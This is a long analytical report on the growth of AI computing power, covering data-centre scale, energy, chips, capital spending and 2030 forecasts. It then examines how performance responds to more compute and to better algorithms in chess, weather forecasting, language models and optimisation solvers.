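Spending on computing power can hardly keep growing at its present rate beyond 2029 unless the whole AI industry becomes several times larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, both to train models and to run them for customers. This is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If this spending grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $140 billion a year in late 2027, $490 billion in late 2028 and $1.7 trillion in late 2029. In about two and a half years, it would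 pass the current capital spending on AI by all companies together, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

### The largest machines

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a United States government machine with about 28,000 Nvidia chips, which cost about $200 million and drew 13 megawatts (MW). By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 American households. Pilz and colleagues found that the power demand of the leading machines doubled each year, while their cost grew by a factor of 1.9 and their number of chips by a factor of 1.6.

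They then extended the trends and projected that the leading machine would match 500,000 H100 chips by June 2026 and a million by June 2027. Growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site already had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026, and that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the record was 1.5 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis. The two datasets may convert other chips into H100s slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a lead of more than seven months over the forecast.

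The largest site by electricity is a different one, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts it at 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five may be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

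Projects under construction suggest that the largest single sites will grow more slowly. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would lengthen the doubling time for the most computing power at one site from seven months to about eleven. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time for power of about sixteen months. Epoch AI does not track every site, so a larger one may be missing. But a gigawatt (1,000 MW) site takes about two years to build, so most sites that could be the largest in mid-2028 should already be visible from above.

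A data centre's size also sets only an upper limit on a training run, because owners divide their sites among many jobs. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Colossus can perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second at peak. At 40% of that, a typical rate in training, it would finish the run in about 72 days.

### Energy and electricity

Physics does set a minimum energy for computation, but today's machines are far above it. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

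**kT ln 2,**

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Colossus uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation at peak, or 500 million times as much. An operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits, however. If it erases a thousand, the remaining gap is a factor of 500,000, or 19 doublings. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading machines improved 1.34-fold a year, which is a doubling every 2.4 years, so closing the gap would take about 45 years.

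Real chips will stop improving well before that, because they have to move charge along wires and keep signals distinguishable from thermal noise. Even if they can get no closer than a thousand times the physical minimum, that would leave about twenty years of progress at the present rate, so the minimum does not limit computing in this decade.

Energy is the more immediate difficulty. Energy efficiency improves by a third each year while training compute grows fivefold, so the energy for the largest run grows about 3.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, so about 70% of the growth in computing capacity (in doublings) came from using more electricity, and only 30% from getting more computation out of each watt.

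Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. If the trend they described continues, the leading machine in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. No industrial site was close to that size when they wrote, and they foresaw trouble with permits, equipment and local opposition. No one had then publicly reported a data centre above one gigawatt, but developers have since built one, on the expected schedule. Growth to nine gigawatts is less certain, because the plans visible so far reach only a little over two by 2028.

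Developers can get around the power limit at any one site by spreading a training run over several. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Spreading a run does not reduce total power demand, which Epoch AI estimates is already tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's consumption.

### Chips, memory and the length of runs

Pilz and colleagues estimated that manufacturers could produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. If the largest machine that year had two million chips, it would use between 1% and 27% of the supply. The range is wide because the researchers were unsure how many chips were produced in 2024 and how fast production would grow.

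Total output matters more, because many developers and their customers compete for the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Output can jump within a few months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Google's chips shipped by Broadcom, their manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

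Memory is one of the scarcer components. A fast AI chip has to wait if data reaches it too slowly, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), a news report on an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, reports that only three suppliers remain and that the shortage lets them raise prices. When memory prices rise, companies spend more without getting more computing.

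So far, developers have increased training compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by lengthening their runs, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical maximum. Extending the 72-day run in the example above to a year would increase its compute about fivefold, which is only one year's growth at the recent pace. After that, compute for the largest runs could grow only as fast as the hardware used for them. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware grows 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's total stock of Nvidia computing power.

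A developer's computing power could still grow faster than the total if the developer took a larger share. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, so they have some room to increase their share. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so this would also only delay the slowdown.

### Capital

The companies that build most of the data centres have increased their spending faster than almost anyone expected. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts it at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. At the end of October, the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. That range was slightly lower than in July, mainly because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after suppliers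 delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it lacked money.

This spending may become harder to fund. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew only 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and it did so as projected. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. If both trends continued for two more years, the companies would have to get nearly half of what they spend from lenders, shareholders or reserves.

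LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five big technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America expects capital spending to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027. But in the bank's November survey of fund managers, according to PYMNTS, 52% expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase it.

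Sources disagree on whether capital is already the main constraint. The Information describes it as the main bottleneck, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said one gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The investment could approach $7 trillion. Epoch AI's lower figure of $38 billion per gigawatt would make it nearly $6 trillion. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two views are compatible if large developers can still raise money while smaller companies that rent out computing cannot.

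The size of the economy is a firmer limit. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4% of the United States' gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Four more years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about 12% of today's output, which is hard to imagine unless AI makes the economy much larger.

### Estimates for 2030

Epoch AI expects the trends in scale to continue until 2030. Pilz and colleagues also expected the trends in chip production and hardware cost to continue, if AI earns enough to justify the investment, and mainly doubted whether there would be enough electrical power. Financial analysts expect a much sharper slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion in 2027, followed by almost no growth until 2030.

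These forecasts imply very different amounts of computing. The top row of the table extends the recent trend. The other rows are based on the assumptions that the largest training run keeps a constant share of the new computing power sold and that runs stop getting longer. Rows in which spending determines growth also depend on the assumption that price-performance continues to improve by 49% a year.

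| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute follows its trend since 2020 | 5 times | 625 times |
| Chip output follows its trend since 2024 | 2.5 times | 39 times |
| Spending grows only as fast as cash from operations | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| Spending stays flat | 1.5 times | 5 times |

The top row requires runs, budgets and the largest developers' share of the world's chips to keep growing together, and each is approaching a limit. The bottom row relies on analysts' consensus, which has a poor record. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for spending in 2026 rose by half, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Growth of around 2.5-fold a year seems the best supported of the four, because manufacturers have sustained it since the surge of 2023. It would still be faster than any growth a fixed budget could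 have bought during the years when Moravec was making forecasts, but it depends on spending continuing to rise by about two-thirds a year.

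## How performance responds to more computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields and found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with about the same gain in performance. If going from 1 unit to 10 brings a certain gain, the next gain of that size takes 100 units and the one after that 1,000. So if the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times as great after four years, but the results would not be 39 times as good.

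### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues measured computing power by the speed of the machines, not by what firms spend on computing, as economists usually do, because a dollar buys more computing every year. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, the first that could play a full game, to a 2019 world championship entrant. For Go, they estimated each program's strength from the rank of its human opponents and the handicap it received. For weather, they used the errors in temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

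Protein folding here means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100 by how well they match the real shape. Oil companies use computers to map rock layers from the way seismic waves travel through them. Performance on this task is measured by the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry.

| Field | Gain for each tenfold increase in computing power | R² | Observations |
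|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 0.94 | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 0.87 | 5 |
| BP's exploratory wells | 43 percentage points | 0.85 | 33 |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

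**1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. An advantage of 242 points gives an expected score of 80%.

R² is the share of the variation in performance that a straight line through the data accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. R² does not measure how much computing power helps. A tenfold increase in computing power goes with almost the same gain in Go as in chess, but R² is much lower for Go because the programs scatter more widely around the line. One likely reason for the wider scatter is a new search method that made Go programs much stronger from 2006.

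The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence than the first three. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing power for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or implausible. For BP, they had to remove a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year, which arose because the easy sites were running out. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points for each tenfold increase, that would add more than 200 percentage points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The downward trend offsets the excess, but computing power and difficulty both rose steadily over the period, so the data can hardly show how large either effect was.

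### Why each step costs so much

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and judges the positions it reaches. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six moves ahead takes a million. Each further move multiplies the number of evaluations by ten. If each also adds about the same playing strength, strength rises with the logarithm of computing power.

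Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how conditions in each box affect its neighbours. Halving each box's length, width and height produces eight times as many boxes, so doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation. Europe's main forecasting centre refined its grid from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes nearly 13,000 times as much computation. Forecasters also repeat each forecast with slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

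One can write the relation as

**P = a + b · log₁₀ C,**

where P is performance, C is computing power and b is the gain for each tenfold increase. If C grows by a fixed percentage every year, log C rises by a fixed amount, and so does P. Exponential growth in computing power therefore buys steady, linear improvement. If computing stopped getting cheaper, each further 242 Elo points would require a machine ten times as expensive as the last, which is why Thompson and colleagues expect many fields to slow down as Moore's law fades. The exact form of the curve is less certain than their title suggests. They also tried a power law, in which performance rises as a small power of computing power, and it fitted the Go data somewhat better and the chess data somewhat worse.

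The choice of scale also affects how large the returns appear. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that Elo is itself a logarithm. One can instead give each player a strength γ, so that player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points to a chess program's rating, which multiplies its γ by 10^(242/400), or about 4.

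Most people judged chess programs more simply, by whether they could beat the best human. Programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average. Against an opponent of constant strength, a program must gain about 380 points to go from scoring 25% to scoring 75%, which takes about ten years at that pace. Someone who only followed matches against champions would have seen programs lose badly for decades, compete closely for about a decade, and then win easily. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached, which corresponds to an expected score of 98% against a player with that rating.

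### How much credit computing power deserves

The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 34 points a year. Programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, so computing power appears to account for 90% of the progress. Thompson and colleagues reach a similar split using R², attributing 88% of the variation to computing power and 12% to everything else, such as better algorithms.

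But the 34 points are not an independent prediction, because they come from a line fitted to the same programs. The agreement would be just as good if computing power had contributed much less. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power really adds b points, and that better algorithms add k points every year regardless of the machine. Each year then brings both 0.14 of a tenfold increase and k points from algorithms. A regression on computing power alone attributes all of this to computing power and finds a slope of

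**b + k/0.14.**

A slope of 242 is consistent with b = 242 and k = 0, but it is equally consistent with b = 100 and k = 20, in which case computing power contributes only 14 of the 34 points. R² would be high in both cases.

Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power causes better performance, mainly by pointing to experiments within the fields they study. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, for example, it takes a forecast that normally runs for one hour and lets it run for two, to check that the extra computation improves the result. In MIT News' *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation*, Thompson adds that NOAA's forecasts improved abruptly when new machines arrived. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would be unlikely to do if speed made no difference. All this is good evidence that computing power helps, but it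 doesn't show how much of the total improvement it produced.

Thompson and colleagues checked their estimates of computing power's effect by comparing changes between successive observations instead of levels, since two quantities can appear related merely because both rise over time. For Go and protein folding, the estimates changed little. The effect on BP's wells fell by half, to 22 percentage points, and the effect on three-day forecasts fell by about a third. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For chess, the estimate dropped from 242 points to 93, with a margin of error from about zero to 200. The researchers note that the test is strict, since programmers may need time to make use of a faster machine.

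In another estimate for chess, the team planning Deep Blue expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points. At that rate, computing power would account for 28 of the 37.6 points gained per year, or three-quarters. At 93 points per tenfold increase, its share would be only a third. The available estimates of computing power's share of the progress therefore range from a third to nine-tenths.

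A high R² does not mean that computing power improves performance by much, and the clearest example is an experiment with proteins. Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, ran the same prediction program with increasing amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase added 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, according to the regression coefficients that Thompson and colleagues report. (Their text describes gains of 3 to 8%, but the other figures in the regression agree only with the smaller values.) Computing power still explained 77 to 97% of the variation, because nothing else was changing. Across the five systems, by contrast, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points, so most of that gain probably came from new methods that made better use of the extra operations.

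Thompson and colleagues partly concede this, since they credit computing power with at least half of all improvement but count the new algorithms that use the extra power as part of its contribution. Thompson told MIT News that nobody simply runs an old program on a faster machine, and that users constantly redesign their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more power. The results are strong evidence that these fields could not have progressed as they did without faster computers, but much weaker evidence for any particular split of the credit between computing power and algorithms.

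### Scaling laws for language models

Developers of language models can measure the response more cleanly, because they can train one design at many sizes within a few months. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, as the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls with training compute C according to

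**L = E + A · C^(−α).**

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, the avoidable loss, shrinks slowly as compute grows. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from a scaling law published in 2022 that halving this loss takes about 90 times as much compute. This implies that α is about 0.15 and a tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss.

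Data enter through the composition of C. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of text, so compute is 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters and D tokens. Fuller versions of the law therefore have separate terms for the two:

**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.**

If the text runs out, the last term stops shrinking however large the model becomes. If the model and the text grow by the same factor, 100 times as much compute requires ten times as much text. Four years of fivefold annual growth in compute would require 25 times as much.

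Loss matters to users only because it affects which tasks a model can do, and a smooth fall in loss can change that fairly suddenly. Suppose that an answer is 100 tokens long, that a single wrong token spoils it and that errors are independent. If the avoidable loss per token is l, the model gets each token right with probability e^(−l) and the whole answer right with probability e^(−100l). The table starts with l = 0.1 and halves it in each later row.

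| Training compute | Avoidable loss per token | One token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.005% |
| 90 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| 8,100 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 730,000 | 0.0125 | 98.8% | 29% |
| 66 million | 0.00625 | 99.4% | 54% |

The success rate on single tokens hardly changes from row to row. Someone who tests only whole answers sees almost no improvement from the first 90-fold increase in compute, and might reasonably conclude that the approach doesn't work. Later increases of the same size add 20 percentage points or more. If compute grows fivefold a year, each 90-fold increase takes about 2.8 years, so the change is sudden only compared with the long period of failure before it. Better methods would shorten these intervals.

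Longer tasks become feasible later because each step adds a chance of error. If errors are independent, a model that makes half as many per step can complete about twice as many steps before its chance of success drops below 50%. Fogelson and colleagues use this to explain why the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, which METR tracks, has grown exponentially. Independence is a strong simplification, since a model may notice a mistake and correct it. Lower loss also doesn't help with every task. *Position* (2023), a critical review of common claims about language models, cites tests of logical reasoning and pattern matching on which larger models did no better.

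### Separating compute from dates

Chess data could not separate the effect of faster computers from that of better algorithms because both improved together. Researchers can separate the two effects in language models because developers release small and large models in the same months. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. With period and developer held constant, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That increase would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

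Over the whole period, the compute used for the best model in the data grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. That is about 12 doublings from compute and 3 from shared progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, although it explains only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Efficiency in using compute varies considerably between developers and between models from the same developer.

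The result for the frontier depends heavily on the starting point. The best early model in Mertens and colleagues' data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had released the stronger and much larger GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Starting from GPT-4, compute contributed 3.3 doublings, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress contributed up to 2.9. The two would then deserve roughly equal credit.

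### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the compute GPT-5 would have needed to continue this pattern at 10²⁷ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

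The saving came from how OpenAI divided the work between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training, which adapts it to the tasks people want done. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. This changed from September 2024 with "reasoning" models. Their developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The resulting models work through a problem at length before they answer.

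Epoch AI estimates that such post-training let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance, though the factor varies from test to test. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

GPT-4.5's performance was consistent with scaling laws. Tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, and GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted. Pre-training still improved models as much as expected, but post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve them. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Training compute therefore explains little about why the most capable models improved during that period.

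OpenAI's total computing did not shrink, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, mostly for purposes other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. This fits Moravec's argument that faster machines help people find methods. A low compute figure for one training run can therefore leave out the computing that made the run efficient.

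Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to the same level in eight months, and any further growth would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, although a shortage of good training problems could prevent that.

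### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Returns to reinforcement learning follow a different curve from returns to pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on experiments, mostly with mathematical problems. They describe the success rate R on problems held back from training as

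**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).**

As compute increases, the success rate rises from its starting value, R₀, toward a ceiling, A. It rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and finally levels off. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

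Some changes of method only made a model approach its performance ceiling faster, but others raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of additional computing power for reinforcement learning would have reached 0.61 with the old method. Using computing power to train a larger model could still help, because larger models had higher ceilings.

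It is unclear how often reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematical problems. Most often, the share of problems a model solved on one attempt rose after training, while the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. This suggests that training made the models more reliable at approaches they already had, but suppressed some rarer ones that occasionally worked.

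There were exceptions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model nearly always failed, one trained model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. In a wider comparison, 12.7% of that model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the original could never have found it.

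### Returns to inference compute

A model can also improve its results by using more compute after training, either by reasoning for longer or by trying again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

**1 − (1 − p)^n.**

If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a hundred attempts raise its chance of success to 99%, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. The chance rises to only 1% when the initial rate is 0.01%, and there is almost nothing to gain when it is already 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore places the highest returns to inference compute where a model is competent but still fails often.

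Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured these returns on several difficult tests by giving six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, since the budgets did not all grow by the same factor.

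| Test | Tokens allowed per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
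| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The same kind of extra compute therefore helps about a hundred times as much on one test as on another. The differences between models were large, and FrontierMath's figure rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model received credit if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs it was told after each submission whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

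Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two smaller models on competition mathematics and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined.

A problem that takes ten million tokens to solve is feasible, but solving it will not be routine until tokens become cheap enough or a later model needs fewer. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six tests, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, where extra tokens had brought some of the largest gains.

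## How better algorithms lower the computing power needed

A newer model that solves a problem with fewer tokens needs less computing power even on the same chips. Researchers measure this kind of algorithmic progress by fixing the result, such as a provably best timetable or a certain test score, and comparing how many operations the old and new methods need to reach it. Timing both programs on one machine gives roughly the same answer.

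The gain from a better algorithm usually depends on the size of the problem. Bubble sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours, takes about N² steps for N names, while better sorting methods take about N × log₂ N. The better method saves a factor of about 100 on a list of 1,000 names and about 50,000 on a list of a million. It may require a large fixed amount of work, which makes it slower on short lists. As computers get faster, people sort longer lists, so the same method saves more work.

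*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) summarises two surveys of how common large gains from better algorithms are. In 2013 Katja Grace looked at six fields, including factoring, game playing and physics simulation, and found that the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Sherry and Thompson (2021), drawing on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, found that algorithms had improved little or not at all for about half of the problems they studied. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that 30 to 43% of the algorithm families in their study had improved faster than hardware at an input size of a million. An average over all fields would therefore be a poor guide to any one of them.

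### Old solvers on new machines

The most direct way to separate the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware is to run old and new programs on both old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for propositional satisfiability (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver looks for a way to label each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

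| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| Newer solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| At least one older solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one newer solver | 124 | 198 |

The newer solvers on the old machine did about as well as the older solvers on the new machine, or slightly better. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

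The last two rows also show why the gain can't be split simply between hardware and algorithms. A faster machine and better solvers each added 37 problems alone, but together they added 111, so a third of the gain required both. The Shapley value, a common way to divide such a gain, averages what each factor adds over every order in which they could be introduced. Hardware adds 37 problems if it comes first and 74 if it comes second, for an average of 55.5, and the figures for algorithms are the same. For the average solver, this method attributes 45% of the gain to hardware and 55% to algorithms.

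This nearly even result depends partly on how the researchers set up the contest. They chose problems within reach of the old solvers but still challenging for the new ones. They also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and used only programs that run one step at a time, so the 2019 machine could not use most of its memory or its parallel processors.

Some solvers gained far more from the new machine than others. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, as Moravec would have expected of an old program. Satz, from 1998, improved only from 7 to 9, and Grasp, from 1996, from 73 to 76. Twenty years of faster hardware barely helped these two, as McCarthy would have predicted. In the worst case, each further variable doubles a solver's work, so a machine 100 times as fast can handle fewer than seven more variables in the same time. MapleSat19, which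 won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new machine but the fewest of the three newer solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

### Planning problems

Businesses use linear programming to find the cheapest or most profitable plan, such as how much of each product a factory should make, when all costs and limits are simple sums. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problem much harder.

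Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the effect of hardware by running an old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, where it ran about 20 times as fast (4.3 doublings). To measure the effect of algorithms, they ran solvers from both ends of the period on the modern machine. The newer solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear problems (3.2 doublings) and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones (5.6 doublings). They could not test the newer solvers on the old hardware, because no current solver would run on the old 32-bit computers.

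Speedups varied enormously around these averages. One mixed-integer problem went from 54 seconds on the old system to 1.6 on the new one, a speedup little greater than the hardware alone would give. Another went from more than 32 hours to under 3 seconds, because the new solver finished at the first step, whereas the old one had split the problem into about 28,000 smaller ones.

The factor of 50 also leaves out the problems on which algorithms helped most. No old solver could finish 149 of the problems in a standard collection within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, these made up 62% of the collection, and the newer solvers took 104 seconds on average, a gain of more than 800-fold from software alone.

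Koch and colleagues describe a typical history for mixed-integer problems. Better algorithms almost always make a problem solvable in the first place. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, and after that further gains come mostly from hardware. If this is right, better algorithms make these problems feasible, and hardware plays a larger part later, in making them routine.

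One of their own examples, a very large linear problem, fits less well because a shortage of memory was a large part of the obstacle. The problem appeared in 2008 with 29 million variables, and the suitable method needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few machines then had. The first solution came in 2009 and took 139 days, because the program had to keep its data outside main memory. A later machine with ample memory and 88 processor cores took 16.5 hours.

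Solvers seem to have improved faster in earlier decades. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that, on fixed hardware, commercial solvers doubled their speed on 1,892 mixed-integer problems every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that uses such solvers, cites a similar gain of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015. By contrast, a 50-fold gain in two decades means doubling only every three and a half years. Much of the difference may come from the problems that the factor of 50 excludes, but progress may also have slowed.

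*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* multiplies the 780,000 by a hardware gain of about 570,000 to get around 450 billion. That product should not be read as the gain of any actual program. Koch and colleagues, whose study covers mostly the same years, found that a solver ran only about 20 times faster on a newer desktop processor.

### A chess champion on a 1994 PC

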